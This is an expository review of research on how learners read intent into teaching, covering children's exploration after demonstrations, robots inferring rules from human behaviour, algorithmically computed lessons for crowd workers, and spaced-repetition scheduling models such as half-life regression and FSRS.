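A pedagogic learner also draws conclusions from the examples a teacher doesn't give. Suppose an adult shows a child that pulling a tube on a toy makes it squeak. Beforehand, the child thought there was an even chance that the toy had a hidden light. A literal learner would still think so, because the squeak has nothing to do with the light. A pedagogic learner would now think a light is less likely, because an adult who knew about one would probably have shown it.

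In the recursive model, a teacher with α = 1 shows only the squeak one time in three when there is a light, because showing the light too would make a literal learner twice as sure of the truth. When there is no light, the teacher always shows only the squeak. A learner who expects the teacher to choose this way and sees only the squeak lowers their estimated probability of a light from 1/2 to 1/4. Another round of the recursion lowers it to 1/6.

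How good the inference is depends on the learner's beliefs about the teacher. If there is an even chance that the adult wouldn't know about a light, the probability of a light falls only to 2/5. If the adult always starts with the squeak and has to leave right after it, the probability stays at 1/2.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, applied this reasoning to a toy with many parts, any of which might do something. A helpful teacher should demonstrate the parts that work and skip the rest, because working parts are rarer and more informative to see. The learner can then assume the teacher has shown everything that works. A child may already believe that most parts of a toy do nothing, but only teaching strengthens that belief.

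### The squeaking toy

To test this, Bonawitz and colleagues built a toy out of colored pipes attached to a board, with four functions that were hard to spot. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a button hidden inside one end of a blue tube lit up the other end, a small pad played notes, and two black tubes contained mirrors that showed the child's face reversed.

Eighty-five children aged four to six played with it, one at a time, in a science museum. The experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways:

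- **Deliberate teaching.** She said she would show the child how her toy worked, pulled the tube to make it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again.
- **Interrupted teaching.** She did the same, then said she had forgotten to write something down and had to go and do it right away.
- **Accidental discovery.** She said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, acted surprised and repeated the action.
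- **No demonstration.** She held up the toy, looked at it with interest for about two seconds and put it down.

In every group she then invited the child to play and figure out how the toy worked, and walked away.

| Introduction | Children | Play time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Share of play time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate teaching | 25 | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
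| Interrupted teaching | 20 | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 20 | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 20 | 206 | 6.15 | not compared | 1.15 |

The taught children differed significantly from the average of the comparison groups on every measure. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain why they explored less.

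The interrupted group is the most useful comparison because these children saw the same demonstration, heard the same words and got the same attention from the adult, but had a reason to think the lesson was unfinished. They found nearly twice as many of the other functions as the children whose lesson was not interrupted.

The evidence on play time is weaker. The test compares the taught group only with the average of the three comparison groups, although Bonawitz and colleagues say it also shows that those three groups were alike. Children who saw the accidental discovery played for just 14 seconds longer than the taught children, so most of the difference in play time comes from the other two groups. The taught children also spent about a third of their time on things other than the squeaker, although Bonawitz and colleagues write in their abstract that these children focused "almost exclusively"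 on it.

### Overhearing a lesson

According to the model, a teacher chooses examples to suit what a particular learner already believes. A child who overhears a lesson should therefore draw conclusions from what the lesson leaves out only if it was meant for someone with similar beliefs. Otherwise, the teacher might have skipped a function because the person she was teaching already knew about it.

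Bonawitz and colleagues tested this with another 64 children and the same toy. The experimenter gave one group the lesson directly. A second group watched from about two meters away as she taught another child, and a third watched her teach their own parent. The fourth group saw her make the toy squeak while saying to herself that she liked doing it.

Children who had overheard a lesson to another child behaved much like those taught directly. Of the three other functions, they found 0.75 on average, and the directly taught children found 0.50. Those who had watched their parent's lesson found 1.31, and those who had watched the experimenter amuse herself found 1.00. This time, total play time did not differ significantly between the groups.

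Children may have paid less attention when the experimenter was teaching their parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out completely, but they point out that both overhearing groups were equally likely to learn the squeak. They also don't know whether the children thought adults knew more or less about toys than children do. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz note in *Development of Children’s Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching* that information a beginner needs may be superfluous for someone who knows the subject. Whether a teacher has left something out therefore depends on who the lesson is for.

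The children's inference was reasonable, and it was wrong only because the experimenter was hiding three functions. If she had shown all four, the children would have had little left to find and would have lost little by exploring less. But no teacher can demonstrate what nobody has discovered yet. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that teachers could sometimes let children investigate before teaching them.

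### Teaching that leaves room to explore

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, ran a similar experiment with 148 Hungarian children aged four to six. Their toy also had four functions: a squeaker, lights, a ladybug that climbed a tube when the child pulled a rope, and a periscope with a turtle inside.

The experimenter demonstrated one function of the toy to half of the 128 children in the main groups. The other half explored until they found a function themselves, and the experimenter then briefly took the toy away. In each half, only some children heard the experimenter say "This is how this toy can be played with!" All the children then played alone.

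| First function | What the experimenter did next | Share of play time on that function | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter showed it | Said this was how to play | 52% | 4.44 | 0.72 |
| Experimenter showed it | Broke off to do something else | 29% | 6.16 | 1.34 |
| Child found it | Said "Super!" and that this was how to play | 53% | 5.75 | 1.09 |
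| Child found it | Said only "Super" | 43% | 6.09 | 1.03 |

Children who heard the teaching remark after a demonstration made far fewer discoveries than those who saw the demonstration without it. When children discovered the first function themselves, the remark made almost no difference to what else they found, though those who heard it spent more time on that function. Only the children who had both seen a demonstration and heard the remark explored significantly less than another 20 children who played with no demonstration or comment.

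Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other. Their finding also fits the explanation Bonawitz and colleagues gave for their own result. An adult who comments on a child's discovery did not pick that function from everything the toy can do, so her silence about the toy's other functions is weak evidence that it has none.

The evidence is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. In the planned comparison of the four main groups, the difference in functions found did not reach the significance threshold, which was stricter than usual because there were two tests. With the groups pooled by what the experimenter said, children who had heard the teaching remark tried fewer kinds of action overall (5.09 against 6.12). Zsoldos and Király also replaced children who were unwilling or unable to find a first function, so everyone in the discovery groups had already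 succeeded once. This could make those groups look better than the demonstration groups, but it can't explain why the remark mattered so little within the discovery groups.

A teacher can also say that the lesson is incomplete. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* (Burdett, Dean and Ronfard, 2017) describes an experiment by Kittredge, Klahr and Fisher in which children looked for toy animals hidden in a model forest. One group received no instructions, and a second learned one way of looking. A third learned the same method, but the teacher added that there could be lots of other ways to find animals.

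Children who learned only the method explored less and found fewer animals than children given no instructions. Children who also heard the remark used the method but tried others too, and they did as well as those given no instructions. Burdett and colleagues don't report the size of these effects. In the model, the learner infers from the remark that this teacher would leave things out even if they existed, so their omission is no longer evidence that they don't exist.

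How a teacher words a demonstration can also matter. Burdett and colleagues cite an experiment in which children were more likely to copy unnecessary steps when the teacher said "this is how we do it" than when the teacher said "this is how she always does it".

### Judging a teacher who leaves things out

A learner who discovers that a teacher left something out can take this into account the next time. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, found that children do this by the age of six or seven. The children first explored a toy, then watched a puppet teach someone else about it by demonstrating one function. The toy looked the same to all the children, but for some it had only that function and for others it had three more. Children rated the puppet lower if it had left functions out, even though the demonstration was the same.

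In a second experiment, a teacher showed six-year-olds one function of a new toy. The children explored the toy more broadly if the same teacher had left something out before. All the children saw the same demonstration, so the difference came from how much they trusted the teacher to show everything.

Younger children find this harder. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) showed children two puppets that each demonstrated one function of a toy to Elmo. The children had already watched a video of an adult discovering everything each toy could do, so they knew that one toy had a single function and the other had four. They rated each puppet's teaching on a scale from 0 to 20, marked with frowning and smiling faces.

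The 28 six- and seven-year-olds rated the puppet that left out three functions lower than the fully informative puppet, whichever they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the fully informative puppet first. When 32 four-year-olds saw both puppets and only had to choose the better teacher, they chose the fully informative one.

Gweon and Asaba think that young children may struggle to imagine what else the teacher could have done. They compare this to how children judge sentences. Four-year-olds who are shown a picture of a sleeping cat, cow and dog accept the sentence "the cat and the cow are sleeping", which is true but leaves out the dog. They reject it if it begins with "only", which brings the missing alternative to mind.

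Many of the children who explored less after Bonawitz and colleagues taught them were in this younger age group. They seem old enough to conclude that a teacher has shown them everything, but may not yet recognize when a teacher hasn't. However, rating someone else's teacher is a different task from deciding how much to explore, and the evidence that children adjust their own exploration comes from six-year-olds.

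### When the learner misjudges the teacher

A learner can also misread an omission that wasn't meant to teach anything. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that knows walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person walk somewhere to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person, who is just trying to get there, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person would always take the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one will therefore conclude, when the person takes the pavement, that the grass is forbidden.

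Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot raises its estimate to 2/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that the person is teaching, becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If the person was only walking, the pedagogic robot has drawn far too strong a conclusion from their staying off the grass.

Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse in general: a literal robot watching a person who is teaching, or a pedagogic robot watching a person who isn't. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ for the corresponding robots, and U for the payoff they share. The payoff could be how accurately the robot infers the rules or how well it then acts on them. The four pairings always rank as follows:

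> U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

> U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
>
> U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀.
>
> U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

This holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as trying to teach the literal robot does no worse than simply doing the task. The pedagogic robot with a literal human performs worst, so assuming that someone is teaching when they aren't is the worse of the two mismatches.

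This doesn't settle which robot to build, though. Suppose that after watching the person, the robot can cross the grass, which gains 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 point if it isn't. A pedagogic robot crosses only if the person did, whereas a literal robot always crosses, because even after seeing the person stay on the pavement, a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 points outweighs a two-in-three chance of losing 1.

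| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The average payoffs follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the literal robot does better in the worst case. But if more than a third of people are teaching, the pedagogic robot does better on average. The choice between the robots depends on how many people teach and how closely they match the robot's model of teaching.

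### Real people and a better model of them

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the routes of the 60 people in Ho and colleagues' colored-tile experiment, some of whom were teaching and some just doing the task. Each robot had to work out which of the three colors carried a penalty, and it guessed the most probable of the eight possible combinations.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pedagogic robot should have had the advantage with people who were teaching, but the literal robot did slightly better, though not significantly. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated ones who behaved exactly as the teaching model assumes, the pedagogic robot did better. It therefore lost its advantage with real people because they didn't behave as the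 model assumes.

Part of the gap comes from variation among people. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the people asked to teach, and the literal model fit the rest better. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

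Milli and Dragan then tried a model in which each move a person made could be literal or pedagogic. An even mixture predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, but a robot that used it was no better at working out the rules.

They explain how this can happen with a small example. A robot has to tell whether a person wants A or B. In nine recorded cases, people who wanted A did x twice and y once, while people who wanted B did y twice and z four times. Only y is ambiguous. The first model matches these frequencies exactly and gives y a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so seeing y leaves the robot at even odds. The second model wrongly gives y a probability of 2/3 when the person wants B, and it makes the recorded behavior four times less likely. Yet when the robot sees y, this model favors B by two to one, which is correct in two of the three cases. Across all nine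 cases, the probability it assigns to the true goals is 4/27, against 1/8 for the first model. (The published proof has an extra factor of 2/3 that would reverse the result, but the recorded cases give 4/27.)

The second model does better because one error offsets another. The robot starts with even odds, although B is twice as common in the records. If it started with the right odds, the first model would do just as well. A more realistic model of people can therefore make a robot's conclusions worse if the robot's other assumptions are still wrong.

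### Lessons for learners who notice omissions

In a computed lesson, the program is the teacher and the person is the learner. A lesson optimized for a literal learner corresponds to H₁, and a person who reads intent into it corresponds to R₁. By Milli and Dragan's ranking, this should be the best pairing, but only if the person knows what the teacher was trying to achieve and what it assumed about the learner. The children with the squeaking toy correctly saw that the demonstration was deliberate, but they wrongly assumed its purpose was to show them everything the toy could do.

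A program could easily cause the same misunderstanding. If its only target is for the child to know how to make the toy squeak, and each demonstration is penalized, the best lesson is to demonstrate the squeak once. A literal learner would still think the toy was as likely as before to have a light. A pedagogic learner would think a light was less likely and might not look for one. This would not count as a failure, because the program's teaching risk covers only the squeak.

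Set cover can produce misleading omissions too. In the earlier table of four safe mushrooms, the shortest lesson showed only A and B, because every wrong hypothesis made one of them poisonous. A person who thought other combinations were possible and expected a teacher to point out every safe mushroom would conclude that C and D are poisonous, though both are safe. A literal learner with the same hypotheses would only remain unsure about them.

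The experiments with children suggest that a teacher can avoid this problem by saying that the lesson is incomplete or by letting the learner make the first discovery. A teacher that can only choose a set of examples can do neither, but it can work out what a literal learner and a pedagogic learner would each conclude, and lengthen the lesson if they would disagree. In the mushroom case, adding two more examples, C and D, leads both learners to the right answer.

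## Tests of computed lessons on people learning categories and rules

The best way to teach a threshold to a version-space learner is to show one example just below it and one just above. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) report in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* that people given a lesson of this kind did worse than people who saw random examples. The researchers used a model of human memory to work out which examples should suit people better.

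### Examples far from the boundary

People sorted horizontal lines into two categories by length. The boundary was at 0.5 on a length scale from 0 to 1. The categories overlapped, so a line above the boundary was likely, but not certain, to be in the "long" category, and even the best rule would be wrong 21.6 percent of the time.

Patil and colleagues used the generalized context model, in which a person stores every training example and compares each new line with all of them. If S₁ and S₂ are the line's total similarity to the stored examples of each category, then:

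> P(category 1) = (b + S₁)^γ / [(b + S₁)^γ + (b + S₂)^γ]

A stored example at distance d adds e^(−cd) to its category's total, and b stands for irrelevant memories. The exponent γ reflects how much a person retrieves from memory before answering. When γ is high, the person nearly always chooses the category with the larger total, and lower values make the answers more erratic.

Patil and colleagues fitted the model to people's average answers in an earlier experiment by Giguère and Love, which gave b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.80. For comparison, they made a high-capacity version with γ ten times larger.

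Suppose a lesson has ten short lines at 0.435 and ten long lines at 0.565, and the learner then sees a line at 0.75. The high-capacity learner classifies it as long more than 99.9 percent of the time, but the fitted learner does so only 71 percent of the time, because for that learner the line is almost as similar to the short lines as to the long ones. If the training lines are at 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the fitted learner classifies it as long 97 percent of the time.

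The teacher had to choose 20 training lines. The best lesson for the fitted model put them in two clumps far from the boundary. The other lessons in the table served as comparisons.

| Lesson | Predicted error, fitted model | Predicted error, high-capacity model |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Lines spread evenly outward | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
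| Random lines | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Patil and colleagues divided 600 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, among the four lessons. The workers classified the 20 training lines with feedback and then 60 test lines without it. Workers taught with the far clumps or the spread lines did significantly better on the test than those taught with random lines, while those taught with the near clumps did significantly worse. The fitted model predicted this pattern, but the high-capacity model did not. Poor eyesight is unlikely to explain these results, since 97 percent of the workers could pick the longer of the two near-boundary lines when they saw them side by side.

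The computed lesson raised test accuracy only slightly. In a talk, Zhu reported 72.5 percent accuracy with the computed lesson and 69.8 percent with random examples. The model had predicted a gain of almost nine points, though its predictions may use a different measure.

The random lesson also sometimes labeled a long line "short" because the categories overlapped, while the computed lessons labeled every line by its side of the boundary. Some of the gain may therefore come from cleaner labels, though these weren't enough to make the near clumps work well. The spread lines worked about as well as the far clumps, so the trial is better evidence for keeping most examples away from the boundary than for one exact arrangement.

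### Teaching crowd workers to classify images

Lines differ only in length, but a photograph has many features that a person might use to sort it. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) therefore collected information about how people sort a set of images before computing a lesson for other people.

Their learner keeps scores for hypotheses, much like the score-keeping learner, but acts on one hypothesis at a time. It keeps that hypothesis until an example contradicts it, then draws another at random in proportion to the scores. A contradiction multiplies a hypothesis's score by:

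> 1 / (1 + e^(αm)), where m is how confident the hypothesis was in the wrong label

With α = 2, a hypothesis that was wrong with a confidence of 1 keeps 12 percent of its score, and one wrong with a confidence of 0.1 keeps 45 percent. As α grows without limit, the modeled learner becomes a version-space learner.

The teacher wants the shortest lesson that brings the learner's expected error down to some level ε. This problem is NP-hard because it includes set cover. Singla and colleagues' algorithm, STRICT, builds the lesson greedily, at each step adding the example that most increases:

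> F = Σ (starting score of h − score of h after the lesson) · (error rate of h)

Suppose the target and two wrong hypotheses, A and B, each start with a score of 1/3. A mislabels 40 percent of the images and B mislabels 10 percent. One image would cut A's score to 45 percent of its starting value, and another would cut B's to 12 percent. The first image would add 1/3 · 0.55 · 0.4 = 0.073 to F and the second would add 1/3 · 0.88 · 0.1 = 0.029, so the teacher shows the first image, although it removes less of the score.

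STRICT stops when the remaining scores, weighted by error rate, add up to no more than ε times the target's starting score. Correct examples never lower the target's score, so the total of all the scores is still at least that starting score. The expected error is the weighted sum divided by this total, so it is at most ε. Singla and colleagues also prove that the lesson is at most a logarithmic factor longer than the best lesson for a stricter error level, which is ε/32 with 16 equally likely hypotheses.

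Singla and colleagues tried STRICT on three tasks. In the first, they used drawings of two invented insects that differed in the size and color of their heads, and chose the hypotheses themselves.

The second task was to tell butterflies from moths. Sixty workers labeled 160 photographs, and a program used their answers to infer a map of the photographs and the dividing line each worker seemed to be using. The hypotheses were fifteen of these lines plus the line that best separated the two classes.

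In the third task, workers had to recognize an endangered woodpecker, and the hypotheses were simple rules about features such as a red crown. Singla and colleagues set α to 2 in all three tasks instead of fitting it.

The insect task had 780 workers, the butterfly task 300 and the woodpecker task 520. At the end, each worker classified 10 or 16 new images without feedback. Workers taught with STRICT did significantly better than untaught workers on all three tasks.

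The comparison with other lessons is less decisive. For the insects, STRICT beat both random examples and the set-cover lesson for a version-space learner (p = 0.05 for each). For the woodpeckers, it beat the set-cover lesson (p = 0.002), but its advantage over random examples was not significant (p = 0.07). Singla and colleagues report that STRICT also did better for the butterflies, but give no significance test against the other lessons. Their tests compare group averages at each lesson length, so they rest on few data points despite the large number of workers.

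The set-cover lesson began with difficult images, since a version-space learner needs to see each only once. STRICT moved from easy images to harder ones, as the omniscient teacher of a gradient learner also tends to do.

### Adding explanations

In these trials, workers were told only whether their answers were right. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, extended STRICT to more than two categories and added pictures showing which parts of an image mattered. To make these pictures, they trained a neural network to classify the images and highlighted the regions that most influenced its classification. After each learner's answer, the screen alternated every half second between the image and its highlighted version.

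Mac Aodha and colleagues' teacher, EXPLAIN, favors images whose highlighted regions are small and distinct, and images that resemble others in the same category. They added the second criterion because STRICT tended to pick outliers. They describe both criteria as part of the learner model, but in the published formula the corresponding terms multiply every hypothesis's score by the same amount, so they cancel out when the scores are converted to probabilities. The criteria therefore affect which images the greedy teacher picks, but not the probabilities the modeled learner assigns to the hypotheses after seeing those images.

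The hypotheses were 100 linear classifiers built on the network's own features, and Mac Aodha and colleagues set the other parameters by hand. The trial had about 40 Mechanical Turk workers for each lesson and task. Workers saw 20 teaching images and then classified 20 new ones, with these average scores:

| Task | Random images | Random images with explanations | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
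| Five butterfly species | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Three kinds of retinal scan | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Adding explanations to random images raised scores in every task, by two points for the butterflies and by about 12 for the others. The fairest test of EXPLAIN's choice of images is therefore a comparison with random images that also have explanations. Learners taught by EXPLAIN scored 10 points higher on the retinal scans and one point higher on the butterflies, but more than 12 points lower on the Chinese characters. Mac Aodha and colleagues report no significance tests for these averages. If individual scores vary by 15 to 20 points, the difference between two groups of 40 has a standard error of about four points, so the butterfly results could easily be due to chance.

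The results on Chinese characters show how a computed lesson can fail. The fourth image in EXPLAIN's lesson was difficult and looked very different from the third, though both showed the same character, and most workers got it wrong. Every worker in the EXPLAIN group saw the same sequence, so a bad choice of image affected them all, whereas random lessons differed from worker to worker.

Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the network's measure of similarity differed from people's. They asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance, rebuilt the hypotheses from those groupings, and rated the explanations by hand. With these changes, workers taught by EXPLAIN scored 65.4 percent, the best result for this task. STRICT also used the new groupings, but the score for workers it taught rose only about one point, to 53.1 percent. It isn't clear how much of EXPLAIN's gain came from the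 new groupings rather than the new ratings.

### Planning when the teacher cannot see what the student believes

STRICT and EXPLAIN fix their lessons in advance, so a worker who misunderstands an early image still gets the same later ones. Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, developed a teacher that adapts to each worker's answers. It models the worker as a gradient learner whose memory fades, so each example counts β times as much as the one after it. If β is 0.5, an example from four rounds ago has a sixteenth of the weight of the latest one. The teacher first estimates how quickly a worker's memory fades, then asks for a label in every round before revealing the right one. Zhou and colleagues tried it on crowd workers and describe the results as promising.

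Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2016), in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, went further by letting the teacher decide when to teach and when to test. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes someone acting on a system whose state they cannot see directly. In teaching, it has these parts:

- The state s is what the student currently believes.
- The action a is an activity: an example, a quiz question, or a question followed by the correct answer.
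- The observation z is the student's answer, if there is one.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the activity moves the student from s to s′.
- O(z | s, a) is the probability that a student in state s gives the answer z.
- Each activity has a cost, which here is the time it takes.

The teacher keeps a probability b(s) for each state and updates it as follows:

> After an example: b′(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over s
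>
> After an answer z: b′(s) ∝ O(z | s, a) · b(s)

In one of Rafferty and colleagues' tasks, people used sums such as A + B = 3 to work out which number from 0 to 5 each of six letters stood for. A smaller version with three letters and the numbers 0, 1 and 2 has six possible mappings. Suppose the teacher initially gives each mapping a probability of 1/6, and the target is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2. The student holds one mapping at a time, forgets earlier examples, and ignores a contradicting example 15 percent of the time.

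The teacher shows A + B = 1. Two mappings fit, and each of the other four passes 85 percent of its probability to those two:

> each mapping that fits: 1/6 + 0.85 · (4/6) / 2 = 0.45
>
> each of the others: 0.15 · 1/6 = 0.025

The teacher then asks for B + C, and the student answers 2, though the right answer is 3. If students answer at random 1.9 percent of the time, the teacher now assigns a 94 percent probability to the student believing A = 1, B = 0, C = 2, and less than 1 percent to the student believing the target.

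The teacher's best next step depends on the learner model. If the teacher next shows B + C = 3, both the target mapping and the mapping A = 0, B = 2, C = 1 fit. A student with no memory is equally likely to switch to either, although the second mapping contradicts the first example. A student who remembers the first example can only switch to the target.

To choose an activity, the teacher simulates a sample of possible activities two or three steps ahead, including the answers the student might give. It then picks the activity with the lowest expected cost, including an estimate for the teaching still needed afterward.

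Rafferty and colleagues compared three learner models: a student with no memory, one who remembers the last two activities, and one who holds a probability for every mapping and rules out those an example contradicts. They fitted the error rates and the time each activity takes to data from people. The model of the student who remembers two activities fit best when that student ignored 34 percent of contradicting examples. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, suggest that this rate may be so high because the model assumes perfect recall of those two activities.

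Rafferty and colleagues report that, in simulations and experiments with people, planning can speed up learning compared with baselines that included a teacher that chose activities at random. In the letter task, this random teacher often gave questions with feedback, which took 12 seconds each, while the planners used only examples and quizzes, which took about seven. The researchers therefore added a random teacher limited to examples and quizzes. In the second task, people had to discover a number concept such as "multiples of 7". A completely random teacher frustrated them so much that the researchers changed it to show numbers inside and outside the concept equally often.

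### A replication with simulated students

Brückner and Nioche rebuilt the planners and tested them on simulated students, with 50 runs for each combination. They also tested a simpler teacher that gives whichever example should most reduce the student's uncertainty. The table shows the median teaching time in seconds for the letter task, including failed runs.

| Teacher | Student with no memory | Student who remembers two activities | Student who weighs all mappings |
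|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 937 | 111 | 69 |
| Largest reduction in uncertainty | 462 | 42 | 42 |
| Planner assuming no memory | 313 | 63 | 42 |
| Planner assuming memory of two activities | 466 | 42 | 42 |
| Planner assuming the student weighs all mappings | 795 | 42 | 42 |

The learner model mattered most for the weakest student, who had no memory. The planner whose model was a student weighing all the mappings failed to teach this student in 96 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent for the random teacher. It overestimated what the student had learned and eventually gave only quizzes, the quickest activity, which taught the student nothing. With the two stronger students, most of the teachers needed six examples, or 42 seconds.

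The replication agreed only partly with the original simulations. When neither the planner nor the student had memory, the replication's result was 313 seconds, while Rafferty and colleagues had reported about 810. In the number task, the original study found that planning clearly beat the simpler teacher, but Brückner and Nioche found no clear advantage. For example, when teaching the range 64 to 83 to a student who remembered two activities, the simpler teacher needed 12 seconds in the replication and 230 in the original.

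Brückner and Nioche did not test people, so these differences don't show that the human results were wrong. The differences suggest that a teacher who picks informative examples is a more demanding comparison than one who picks at random. Brückner and Nioche also doubt that the student with no memory is a realistic model, since it often failed to learn the mapping, while most people in the original study seem to have learned it.

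### Short lessons and immediate tests

The trials with lines and images all taught people to sort pictures into a few categories and tested them immediately, usually after about 20 examples. The trials compared computed lessons with random examples or another algorithm's output, never with an experienced teacher's lesson. A gain over random examples is therefore weak evidence that a computed lesson would improve on a good teacher's.

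An immediate test may also favor lessons that make practice easy. In Patil and colleagues' trial, people who saw the far clumps gave the best possible answer on 90 percent of training lines, against 65 percent for those who saw random lines. The trial can't show whether their advantage would have lasted a week. Patil and colleagues' learner model can't predict this either, because it never forgets an example. Zhou and colleagues' learner does forget, but its memories fade with each new example rather than with time. Neither model can predict when a student needs to review, which is the main question in teaching vocabulary with flashcards.

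## Scheduling reviews with a model of forgetting

A student with a deck of flashcards will eventually see every card, so the teacher's main decision is when to show each one. The teacher wants the student to remember all the cards while spending as little time as possible on review. The learner model has to predict how memory fades between reviews and how much each review strengthens it.

Spreading reviews over time, known as spaced repetition, usually works better than cramming. *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning* (Settles and Meeder, 2016) describes an early demonstration from the 1880s, in which Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for nonsense syllables. He did about as well with practice spread over three days as with twice as much practice in a single day.

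### Forgetting curves

A forgetting curve gives the recall probability m at time t after the last review. Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Human Learning*, use the two most common forms:

> exponential: m = e^(−nt)
>
> power law: m = (1 + ωt)^(−n)

Here n is the forgetting rate and ω sets the time scale. One can also write the exponential curve as m = 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life, the time recall takes to fall to 50 percent.

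The two curves can agree at first and then diverge. Suppose both put recall at 90 percent after one day, and the power law has n = 1. After ten days the exponential curve predicts 35 percent recall and the power law 47 percent. After 50 days they predict 0.5 percent and 15 percent.

In Tabibian and colleagues' model, a review brings recall back to 100 percent and also changes the forgetting rate, n. A review multiplies n by (1 − α) if the student remembered the item and by (1 + β) if the student forgot it. With α = 0.5, each successful review doubles the half-life.

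### Half-life regression

Settles and Meeder developed half-life regression for the language app Duolingo. It predicts a half-life from a list of features x and their weights Θ:

> h = 2^(Θ·x)

Some features count how often the student has seen the word, how often they remembered it and how often they got it wrong. About 20,000 others identify the word and its grammatical form, so that harder words can have shorter half-lives.

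Two older methods are special cases with fixed weights. In the Leitner system, a student keeps cards in boxes with review intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days, and moves a card up a box after a correct answer and down a box after a wrong one. This corresponds to a weight of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, so three correct answers and one error give a half-life of 2², or four days. In Paul Pimsleur's audio courses, each interval is about five times the previous one, regardless of what the student remembers.

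Settles and Meeder fitted the weights to Duolingo's records by minimizing:

> (p − p̂)² + c · (h − ĥ)² + λ‖Θ‖²

Here p is the share of correct answers for a word in one session, and p̂ and ĥ are the predictions. A half-life can't be observed directly, so they estimated h from each session. For instance, if a student gets a word right half the time after 1.7 days, the estimated half-life for that word is 1.7 days.

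They trained the model on the first 90 percent of 12.9 million records and tested it on the rest. In the table, AUC is the probability that a method predicts a higher chance of recall for a randomly chosen remembered word than for a randomly chosen forgotten one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average error in predicted recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life regression | 0.128 | 0.538 |
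| Half-life regression without word features | 0.128 | 0.537 |
| Leitner | 0.235 | 0.542 |
| Pimsleur | 0.445 | 0.510 |
| Logistic regression | 0.211 | 0.513 |
| Always predicting the average, 85.9% | 0.175 | not applicable |

Half-life regression had a little over half the average error of the Leitner system, but it was no better at identifying which words a student would forget. Its low error is also less impressive than it looks, because students answered correctly about 86 percent of the time, so a program that always predicted perfect recall would have an average error of about 0.14.

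### Difficulty, stability and retrievability

The flashcard program Anki offers a scheduler called FSRS (Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler). As Domenic explains in *Spaced repetition recap*, it describes each card with three quantities. Difficulty (D) is a number from 1 to 10, stability (S) is the number of days it takes for the probability of recall to fall from 100 to 90 percent, and retrievability (R) is the probability of recall at a given moment.

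According to *The History of FSRS for Anki*, version 4 introduced a power-law forgetting curve in July 2023. Mojimori's *Spaced Repetition Algorithms* gives one such curve:

> R = (1 + t/(9S))^(−1)

At t = S this equals 0.9, as the definition of stability requires. FSRS-6, a later version, also fits the exponent.

After a successful review that the student rates "good", the new stability is:

> S · [1 + a · (11 − D) · S^(−b) · (e^(c(1 − R)) − 1)]

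Stability therefore grows most for easy cards, for cards whose stability is still low, and for cards the student had nearly forgotten. For example, a card might have a difficulty of 5 and a stability of ten days, with a = 6, b = 0.2 and c = 0.75. Its stability rises to about 28 days if the student remembers it when R is 90 percent, and to about 67 days if the student remembers it when R is 70 percent. Waiting longer increases the gain from a successful review but also the risk of failure, and a separate formula lowers the stability after a failure.

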